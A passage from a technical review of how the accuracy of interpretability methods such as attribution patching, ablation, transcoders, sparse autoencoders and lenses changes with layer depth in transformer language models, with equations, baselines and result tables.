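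Saturation can happen in any layer, but cancellation should be a greater risk for early components. An effect can pass through or around each later layer, so a component followed by ten layers can reach the output through 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of layers, while a component in the last layer has only the direct route. This greater risk is inferred from the number of routes. Kramár and colleagues compare how efficiently each method finds important components across the whole network, but they do not compare errors by layer. Cancellation tended to depend on the particular pair of prompts, so averaging over many prompts reduced the problem.

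Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provide a partial profile by layer. They approximate the error with the first term that a linear estimate leaves out:

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where δ = a′ − a, and H describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score, with higher values meaning less reliable. For Pythia-410M on the IOI task, the score was highest in layers 11 to 15 of 24, in the middle of the model. Those are also the layers that contain the circuit for this task, so a task that relies on other layers could have a different profile. The score is only a moderate guide to the actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

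Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error arises after the patched component. The curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

These errors can change which components appear in a circuit. In GPT-2 Small, a layer 4 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on the IOI task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Adding the missing term moved it up to 12th.

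The same correction can increase the error when the patch is large. For Pythia-410M on IOI, it raised the error on the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps, with a new gradient and correction at each, reduced the error to 18%. The number of layers between the components and the output was the same in all three cases.

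### Self-repair

Exact patching has a different weakness in that it can underestimate a component's importance. Researchers often measure importance by ablating the component, which means replacing its activation with zeros, an average or an activation from unrelated text. If the output barely changes, the component seems unimportant, but later components may have partly compensated for the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers and observed other layers compensating.

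Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same phenomenon for individual heads. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can calculate how much each head's output adds directly to the score of the correct next token. They define

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the ablation shows 40% of the head's direct contribution.

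Rushing and Nanda ablated heads in several models, using a million tokens of ordinary text for Pythia-1B. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss, and the model did better without the head. So no single correction factor would recover the true importance of late heads.

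A substantial part of self-repair, possibly 30%, comes from the final normalization step. If S is the scaling factor that divides the stream normally and S′ is the factor after the ablation, then for a head whose output goes straight to the final normalization

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S′ is smaller than S and everything left is amplified. Suppose the original score is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 before rescaling. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its behaviour.

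The result also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M with output from unrelated text shortened the stream on 91% of the selected tokens, while replacing it with zeros did so on all of them.

Other components account for the rest of the self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy the correct name to the output in the IOI task. Two other heads, in layers 10 and 11, normally lower the scores of names that earlier layers have already predicted. When the three copying heads are ablated, these two suppress the correct name less, which raises its score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after such an ablation to these two heads.

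The definition of self-repair depends on a head's direct effect, but early heads often contribute by supplying information to later ones. Their direct effect can be close to zero even when they are essential, so measuring self-repair gives little evidence about whether other components could replace them. These results therefore don't show that ablation fails mainly in late layers.

Ablation also correctly measures how the output changes when a component is missing. It understates the component's importance only when researchers want to know what the component contributes in the intact model.

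### Replacing the MLP layers

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic combined circuit analysis with dictionaries of latents, using a tool called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the same activation that it receives. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so its latents stand in for the computation itself. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and those of all later layers. Leaving out constant terms, the predicted output at layer l is

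ŷ(l) = D(1,l) f(1) + D(2,l) f(2) + … + D(l,l) f(l)

where f(k) lists the latents that read from layer k, and D(k,l) contains the directions they write at layer l. The method then proceeds in four steps:

1. Train the transcoder on the original model's activations, with a penalty that keeps most latents inactive.
2. Replace every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction, while keeping the attention layers. The result is the replacement model.
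3. For a particular prompt, take the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run and hold them fixed. At each layer and token, add the difference between the true MLP output and the prediction. This difference is an error node.
4. Draw a graph of how the input tokens, latents and error nodes influence one another and the output, and remove the parts with little influence.

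Comparing the model from step 2 with the original directly measures how well the transcoder performs across the whole network. With the largest dictionary trained for an 18-layer model, the two models had the same most likely next token on about half of a varied set of prompts.

After step 3 the output always matches, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder missed, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Error nodes influence later parts of the graph, but the graph doesn't explain where they come from. The method doesn't explain the attention patterns either, so it can miss why information moved from one token to another.

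A stricter test is to change some latents and check whether the same change in the original model has the predicted effects. Ameisen and colleagues found that the predictions became less accurate as the effects passed through more layers, and that accuracy fell more for the size of an effect than for its direction. This is more direct evidence that accuracy falls with path length than any result from attribution patching.

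In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is based on the researchers' judgement and reflects every kind of difficulty, such as unexplained attention and graphs too complicated to read, not just accumulated error.

### How errors compound

A simple calculation suggests that replacing many layers should be very costly. If each of 26 replaced layers independently kept 98% of the signal it received, the share left at the end would be

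0.98²⁶ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Working backward, the 50% match rate over 18 layers would correspond to about 96% per layer. That comparison is loose, because a model can lose much of its signal and still rank the same token first, or lose very little and switch between two tokens that were almost tied.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. In a transformer, a replaced layer adds an imperfect output to a stream that also carries everything from earlier layers, rather than filtering the whole signal. Suppose each of the 26 replacements adds an error vector of length e. If the directions are unrelated, the total error has a typical length of √26 × e, or about 5e. If all the errors point the same way, the total is 26e, and if they oppose one another, it could be close to zero. Each layer's individual accuracy doesn't determine which of these happens.

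Errors in attribution patching are far from independent. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the errors of many components on one prompt tend to have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. In a test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

They used this regularity to correct the estimates. For Gemma 2 9B, they measured a small sample of neurons exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only for exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates. A common shift would not have helped if the errors had been independent and centered on zero.

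Averaging over many prompts also fails to remove errors that recur across them. On a factual recall task, corrections learned from other prompts cut the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. These patterns do not always carry over to new prompts, and the same procedure raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5 7B on IOI. All these errors were measured in estimates for one component at a time. They suggest that independent errors are a poor default assumption, but they don't show how errors combine when someone replaces a whole chain of layers.

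Components also interact. Patching two components together has an effect of approximately

effect of both ≈ effect of 1 + effect of 2 + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

where H₁₂ describes how a change in one component alters the model's sensitivity to the other. Even perfect measurements of each component alone leave out the last term. Its sign can vary, so interactions can make a circuit more accurate or less accurate than its parts suggest.

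Errors can grow across layers because replacing one layer changes the input to the next, whose transcoder was trained only on activations from the intact model, but self-repair can dampen them. McGrath and colleagues also found that ablating one layer affected only a small number of later layers, which suggests that many errors do not pass through every remaining step.

Error that appears to accumulate across layers may have a single cause. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much each attention head and MLP layer contributed to OLMo 3 7B's activity along a direction related to refusal. The contributions should have added up to the total activity, but they came to 3.05 times that amount. The calculation had omitted the normalization that this model applies to each layer's output before adding it to the residual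 stream. Including that step brought the sum to 0.9999 of the total over the same layers.

### Comparing models at the right depth

Patching results can also be misleading because they depend on which layer is patched. Once a model has computed its answer, changing the information it used may have no effect. Two models can compute their answers at different depths, so patching both at the same layer may test one before that point and the other after it.

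Reblitz-Richardson found such a case while studying what determines whether Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B refuse a request. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between pairs of similar requests to add or remove harmful content. An asymmetry score is positive if adding harmful content changes refusal more than removing it does, and negative if removing it has the larger effect.

| Patched layer | Llama | OLMo | Difference |
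|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |

Removing harmful content consistently reduced refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14 of Llama, but had almost no effect at layer 16, halfway through the model. Refusal in Llama was apparently already determined by layer 16, while OLMo still responded strongly there. This is a simpler explanation of Llama's layer 16 result than a one-way mechanism in which harmful content can trigger a refusal but removing it cannot undo one. At layer 12, before refusal was determined in either model, the sign of Llama's score reversed and most of the difference between the models disappeared.

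Both layers lie in the middle third of Llama, so grouping layers into early, middle and late would have hidden the problem. Using the same relative depth in both models would not have solved it, because the relevant layer is the one where each model's answer becomes fixed.

These numbers are uncertain. The 95% interval for Llama's score of −0.28 runs from −0.47 to +0.03, so the score's sign is not settled. The interval for the original difference of 1.03 runs from 0.16 to 1.61, which includes the later value of 0.26, and that value has no interval of its own. Removing harmful content at layer 12 of Llama had an effect of −0.11 in the sweep and −0.57 in the full repeat. The example is a good reason to check when a model commits, but it comes from one research program and does not show how often this mistake occurs.

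### When the same behaviour yields different circuits

Besides errors in individual effects, a circuit also depends on how researchers choose and compare its parts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied this in transformers with only eight layers that had to predict the next step of short logical proofs. The proof rules stayed fixed while the names and irrelevant premises varied, so Sheng and Fu could compare circuits without changing the underlying task.

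Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections between components, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline. They overlapped much more when compared by the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties tended to select the same ones in both models. The overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

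The low overlap may not be an error, since the two models may use different mechanisms. The high overlap between heads is more troubling because the selection rule produced part of it. This ambiguity evidently arises with only eight layers, so disagreement between circuits in a deeper model is weak evidence that depth caused the disagreement.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores a circuit by how well it preserves the model's behaviour as the circuit is allowed more connections. This score covers the whole network, so two methods could score the same while making mistakes at different depths.

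A good score for a circuit also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of its components' effects. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method designed for the kind of faithfulness that MIB measures. It estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. Zhang and Wang don't judge GIM's intended use by this result, because estimating individual effects is a different goal from circuit faithfulness.

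### Layer position or path length?

If the number of layers were the main source of error in attribution patching, estimates should be worse in deeper models. Zhang and Wang's results allow a rough check of this. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. In the Greater-Than task, a model must complete a span of years with a later year.

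| Model | Layers | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 15% | – | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | – | – | 61% |

The error does not rise steadily with the number of layers in any column. On IOI, it is almost the same for 12 layers as for 32, and on Greater-Than it is highest in the shallowest model. The task makes a much larger difference. In every model tested on both factual recall and IOI, the error on factual recall is two to three times the error on IOI. The type of patch may explain part of this gap, because the IOI patches came from swapping names and the others from inserting a random token.

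The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because the models also differ in training and size, and their important components may lie at different distances from the output. Gemma splits two-digit numbers into several tokens, which makes its Greater-Than result hard to compare with the others. Still, the table does not support a rule that each additional layer makes the estimates worse.

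Layer position is not a good general explanation either. Attribution patching failed at the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and was least reliable in the middle of Pythia-410M, while the measured self-repair was in later layers. The size of the patch and the nonlinearity of the computation after it explain the attribution patching failures better than layer number does. Self-repair affects even heads in the last layer, where the path to the output contains only normalization.

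The case that path length itself reduces accuracy is strongest for replacement models, where each additional layer adds an approximation and predictions of a change's effects get less accurate with distance. But the transcoder predicts some layers less accurately than others, so a long path may be inaccurate because of its length or because it crosses a few poorly predicted layers. To separate these explanations, researchers could make changes of equal relative size at several starting layers and check the predictions one, five and ten layers later. If path length is responsible, the error should grow with distance by a similar amount from every starting layer.

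## Why would reliability depend on depth, and how can a tool failure be recognised?

The depth profiles in the last four sections differ. Lenses tend to fail in early layers, explanations of SAE latents often score worst in middle layers, and self-repair distorts ablations of some late attention heads. A single cause is unlikely to produce all three patterns. Researchers have proposed several causes, which would affect different tools, and some have much more evidence than others.

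### Growth of the residual stream

Every layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so the stream tends to get longer with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The main consequence, described in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), is that a later layer's output changes the stream's direction less. A vector of length 10, added at a right angle, turns a stream of length 20 by 27 degrees but a stream of length 100 by only 6. However, most models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages such growth, and the layers' relative contributions seem to rise again at the very end of the network.

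Norm growth matters most for measurements that depend on absolute size. As the residual stream's norm grows, a steering vector of fixed length has less effect, and raw reconstruction error looks worse. A linear probe can compensate by using smaller weights. Unexplained variance is a ratio, so if researchers train and score a separate SAE at each layer, norm growth alone can't explain a rise in it.

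### How much adjacent layers share

Lawson and colleagues also asked how long a feature persists as it moves through the model. They trained a single SAE on the activations of all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. The training loss was the fraction of variance left unexplained, so the layers with the largest activations didn't dominate. Because all layers share one dictionary, differences between layers can't come from differences between dictionaries.

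Activations at adjacent layers were similar, and more so in larger models, so the researchers expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. But for a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance in the layer where a latent was active was about a hundred times greater across many tokens than for a single token.

One possible reason is that the model's coordinates change between layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this by using the tuned lens to translate each layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates, but latents did not clearly stay active across more layers. The SAE itself may also make features look short-lived. It kept only 32 latents per activation, so a latent could drop out because others had become stronger, even if its information was still in the stream. A latent's absence at a layer is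 therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

### Massive activations

In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, often including the first. Early MLP layers write these massive activations, which turn the tokens into attention sinks, meaning that they receive attention largely regardless of their content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, shows how massive activations distort SAEs and the scores researchers use to judge them.

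Massive activations can put most of the variance at a layer along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, PC1 accounts for 10% of the variance at layer 0, 59% at layer 2 and about 93% at layers 3 to 6. Its share falls to 78% at layer 9 and 45% at layer 10, then rises to 64% at layer 11. In untrained copies of the model, PC1's share stays near 4% or 5% at every layer.

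If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. Suppose the SAE at each layer of Pythia-160M left 20% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Total explained variance would be 82% at layer 0, 98.7% at layer 4 and 89% at layer 10. The drop after layer 4 would look like a failure in the later layers, although the SAEs would explain the variance outside PC1 equally well at all three layers. In practice, Delisle and Tan's SAEs in the middle of Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

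They also measured both errors for published SAEs. The table compares dictionaries of equal size and similar sparsity within each model:

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Active latents | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 23% | 76 | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 46% | 82 | 20.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | 72 | 24.8% | 25.9% |
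| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 21% | 114 | 22.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 50% | 127 | 18.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 83% | 122 | 25.1% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 27% | 58 | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 50% | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 85% | 62 | 20.0% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 19% | 31 | 40.4% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 50% | 32 | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 84% | 29 | 42.0% | 44.3% |

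Total error is higher at the late layer than at the middle layer in all four models. When error along PC1 is excluded, the late layer remains worse in Llama, but the difference disappears in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B and reverses in Gemma 2 9B, where the middle layer goes from best to worst. The early layer is then the best in all three Gemma models, so this exclusion removes much of the apparent late decline but not every effect of depth.

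Massive activations also affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs from different random seeds and ranked the latents by how much deleting each one raised the model's loss. They counted a latent as matched if another SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction. In five models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

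The cause is that an SAE can build PC1 in many ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u some unrelated direction. One SAE might use a single latent along v, and another might use two latents:

(0.5v + 0.87u) + (0.5v − 0.87u) = v

Both reconstruct v perfectly. But deleting one latent of the pair leaves a large component along u that the original activation did not have, which disrupts the model. The latent then appears very important, although an SAE trained from another seed might use a different u. In four models, removing only the parts of the top latents that lie outside PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

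Delisle and Tan tested this explanation with two interventions:

- *Bypass.* They subtracted PC1 from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest, and added PC1 back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.
- *Magnitude penalty.* They added a penalty on the total strength of the latents, which makes a pair of partly cancelling latents costlier than a single aligned one. In GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

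A comparison of three layers in the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B shows how far the explanation reaches:

| Layer | PC1's share of variance | Top-50 sharing, standard | Top-50 sharing, bypass | Model loss, standard | Model loss, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 68% | 3.25 | 3.24 |
| 12 | 93% | 8% | 92% | 3.23 | 3.22 |
| 23 | 11% | 96% | 92% | 3.67 | 3.67 |

The most important latents were most reproducible at the last layer, yet inserting the SAE there did the most damage to the model. Bypass made almost no difference to that damage, so the damage must have another cause. One possible cause is that no later layer can dampen the errors before they reach the output.

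Massive activations hardly affect linear probes. Removing PC1 from the full activations changed average probe accuracy on four text classification tasks by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models tested. Delisle and Tan did not test stitching maps trained by direct matching, which could be more vulnerable because they favour directions with high variance.

Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models. It cut PC1's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but PC1 still accounted for 99.7% of variance in Qwen 2.5 7B.

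### More features, or features of a different kind

The middle layers might also be hard for SAEs because those layers represent more features, which is plausible given the crowding of the residual stream discussed in the first section. If the main problem were too few latents, a larger dictionary should help most in the middle layers.

In Delisle and Tan's measurements of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, going from 16,000 to 64,000 latents reduced the error outside PC1 from 19.7% to 15.9% at layer 6, from 25.7% to 22.0% at layer 12 and from 25.9% to 21.5% at layer 22, even though the larger SAEs used somewhat fewer active latents. The improvement was about four percentage points at all three layers, which is weak evidence against a shortage of latents specific to the middle layers, though a fourfold increase may be too small to reveal one.

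Some features may not fit an SAE's assumptions. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven points around a circle. An SAE adds up fixed directions, so it would need several latents to cover the circle, and each would look like a separate feature. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work arguing that some of a model's structure is hard to decompose this way. Their SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained in middle layers, but this does not show that non-linear features are the reason or that they are more common there.

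### Distance from the input and the output

A researcher can check an explanation of a latent in an early layer against the tokens that activate it, and an explanation of a latent in a late layer against the words it promotes. A latent in a middle layer is far from both the input and the output. This would fit the results of Liu and colleagues, whose descriptions of inputs scored best at the first layer they tested and whose initial descriptions of outputs scored best at the last.

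There is some evidence that latents become less tied to particular tokens with depth. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured this with the entropy

−Σ p(i) log p(i)

where p(i) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token i in its strongest examples. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose with depth in trained Pythia models but not in random ones.

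High entropy does not always make a latent hard to explain, since some latents in trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Entropy also kept rising towards the output, so entropy alone would not predict a dip in reliability in the middle layers followed by a recovery. That pattern would also require late latents to become easier to check through their effects on the output.

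### The shift towards the next token

A layer's role in the model's prediction also changes with depth. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Lad and colleagues and by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues on these stages of inference. Early layers mix information between tokens, though in models such as Llama much of this mixing also happens in the middle layers. Massive activations then compress the residual stream, and later layers refine the prediction of the next token. These stages aren't universal, since looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, showed no consistent compression.

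*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the change in predictions as "Guess-then-Refine". Early layers favour common tokens, and later layers replace them with tokens that suit the context. How early this happens depends on the task. Predictions of function words such as "the" settle early, while factual recall and reasoning take more layers.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* describes experiments that skipped one layer at a time and measured how the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had little effect on how it processed future tokens, which suggests that these layers mostly refine the current prediction. If patching a late layer at one token has no effect on a later token, that result may therefore be correct rather than a failure of the tool.

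Comparing layers by relative depth is harder when models have different numbers of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) identified three phases of prediction in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In deeper models, the middle phase grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the first and last phases grew only slightly. If the last phase took eight layers, it would fill the final third of a 24-layer model but only the final eighth of a 64-layer one, so "late" layers could belong to different phases in the two models.

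### Which causes have researchers tested?

Massive activations are the explanation with the best experimental support, because when Delisle and Tan changed the suspected cause, the predicted symptoms mostly disappeared. They explain unreproducible latents and misleading reconstruction scores, but not why lenses fail in early layers or why explanations score poorly in middle layers.

There is also direct evidence that insufficient SAE training can lower explanation scores in deeper layers. In Pythia-1B, the scores did not decline overall with depth when the SAEs were trained on a billion tokens. When Heap and colleagues used only a million tokens, the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and fell sharply after that. Training SAEs on a fixed number of tokens could therefore produce a decline that training on more tokens would remove.

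The other causes have weaker support. Lawson and colleagues intervened by translating coordinates, but this had no clear effect. The evidence on the number of features comes from comparing existing dictionaries, and the explanations based on non-linear features and on distance from the input and output rest only on correlations. Skipping layers shows that late layers do a different job, but not that this job makes tools less reliable. To test that, a researcher could train two models that differ only in the layer at which their predictions settle, and check whether the tools' reliability across layers shifts to match.

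### A network that has learned nothing

A low score may mean that the tool failed or that the layer contained nothing for it to find. A high score is ambiguous too, since the tool might score well even where there is nothing to find. One way to check is to apply the tool to a network that has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues did this for SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several alternatives:

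- *Initial weights.* The model as it was before training.
- *Randomized weights.* Every weight matrix contains random numbers with the same mean and variance as in the trained model. A second version keeps the trained input vectors and final matrix.
- *Noise control.* The trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word never has the same input twice.

Each layer studied had its own separately trained SAE. The study covered every layer in the smallest models, every second layer in Pythia-1B and every fourth in Pythia-6.9B. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on text that activated the latent. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the latent.

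Explanations for the random networks often scored about as well as those for the trained model, particularly in the larger models, while those for the noise control scored close to chance. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores fell with depth whether the network was trained or random. The fall in those models is therefore not evidence that later layers hold more abstract ideas, and repeated mixing of tokens might be enough to cause it.

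Scores for random networks can be accurate. A random network still passes on information about its input, so an SAE can correctly find a latent that responds to the word "trainers". But a researcher would be wrong to treat the score as evidence of learned computation. A useful depth profile would show the trained and random scores together, since only the gap between them can reflect what the model learned.

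This test does not work for every score. For example, loss recovered means little in a random network, because the network's predictions are very poor with or without the SAE.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Another baseline keeps the trained model and randomizes the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which one part could not learn freely:

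- *Frozen decoder.* The directions that latents add to the reconstruction are random and never change.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- *Frozen encoder.* The directions that determine when latents activate are random and never change.

The researchers used two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token:

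| Score | Model and layer | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 85.2% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 47.5% |
| Explained variance | Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 88.7% | 81.2% | 55.5% | 56.2% |
| Explained variance | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 80.5% | 69.9% | 42.6% | 42.4% |
| Probe accuracy with one latent | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 72.1% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 63.8% |
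| Probe accuracy with one latent | Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 80.6% | 75.8% | 73.0% | 72.2% |
| Probe accuracy with one latent | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 76.6% | 75.2% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Editing score | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Editing score | Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Editing score | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The explanation scores support this best, at 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.88 for a soft-frozen baseline. The claim is too strong for the other scores, where fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

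The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it seems, because training can add a substantial learned component to every latent. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner baseline, and it explains far less variance. Its probing results are still a serious concern, because at layer 12 a latent with a random decoder direction predicted concepts almost as well as a trained one.

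The editing scores show how a baseline can change the reading of a depth profile. In each test, the researchers replace latents at the name of one city, such as Paris, with those for another, such as Tokyo. The score averages how often the intended fact (such as the country) changes and how often other facts (such as the language) stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave both kinds of fact unchanged.

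The fully trained SAE's score falls from 0.72 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to 0.51 at layer 19. Every dictionary scores about 0.5 at layer 19, so the drop may occur because edits there come too late to change the answer, rather than because the SAE is worse. The same could happen with SAEBench's unlearning score. Replacing the whole activation at the city name would test whether layer 19 is too late. If even that left the answer unchanged, no dictionary could succeed at that location, and the low score would not be evidence about the SAE's quality.

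### Features with known answers

Neither baseline shows whether an SAE finds the right features, because nobody has a complete list of those in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also created artificial activations:

x = Σ b(i) c(i) f(i)

Here each f(i) is one of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, b(i) is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and c(i) is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, so their task was easier than it would be on a real model.

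When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

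TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike many concepts in language. The test shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while learning the wrong features, but it does not estimate how many features an SAE misses in a language model.

It also has no layers. To study depth with planted features, researchers could add known directions to the real activations of each layer, at the same frequency and strength relative to the residual stream. If an SAE recovered them at layer 6 but not at layer 20, it would have failed at layer 20, because the features were known to be there.

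### Fair scores and a second tool

Before looking for a cause, a researcher should check that the decline still appears when reliability is measured on a fair scale. This can matter a lot, as it did for Qwen Scope, a set of published SAEs whose developers excluded activations with extreme norms from training. When Delisle and Tan tested the SAEs for Qwen3 8B on all tokens, total unexplained variance was 102% at layer 7, 23% at layer 18 and 7% at layer 30, a large improvement with depth. When they left out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, the figures were 24%, 33% and 28%, so the differences were modest and the middle layer was the worst.

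The cutoff for excluding high-norm tokens also needs care, because the same multiple of the median norm can filter some layers and not others. Delisle and Tan excluded tokens whose norm was more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. All three cutoffs gave identical results at layers 7 and 18, but at layer 30 the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and left the error at 7%.

If the decline remains, a second tool at the same layer can help locate the problem. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* compared the logit lens with a trained lens similar to the tuned lens. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the trained lens ranked the model's eventual token among its top candidates more often than the logit lens did, starting from the earliest layers. The paper concludes that the information is present early but doesn't align with the directions the final matrix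 uses.

The conclusion that the logit lens missed something in early layers needs another control, because much of the trained lens's advantage there could come from a constant that favours common tokens, as with the tuned lens. The evidence would be much stronger if the trained lens also did better on rare tokens, or with the constant removed.

The second tool should make different assumptions from the first. A linear probe and an SAE could both miss information stored in a non-linear form, so their agreement would not show that the layer lacks that information. A small non-linear probe, checked with a control task, could find the information. If that probe also fails, running it at other token positions would show whether attention has moved the information there.

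## What have audits of interpretability papers found?

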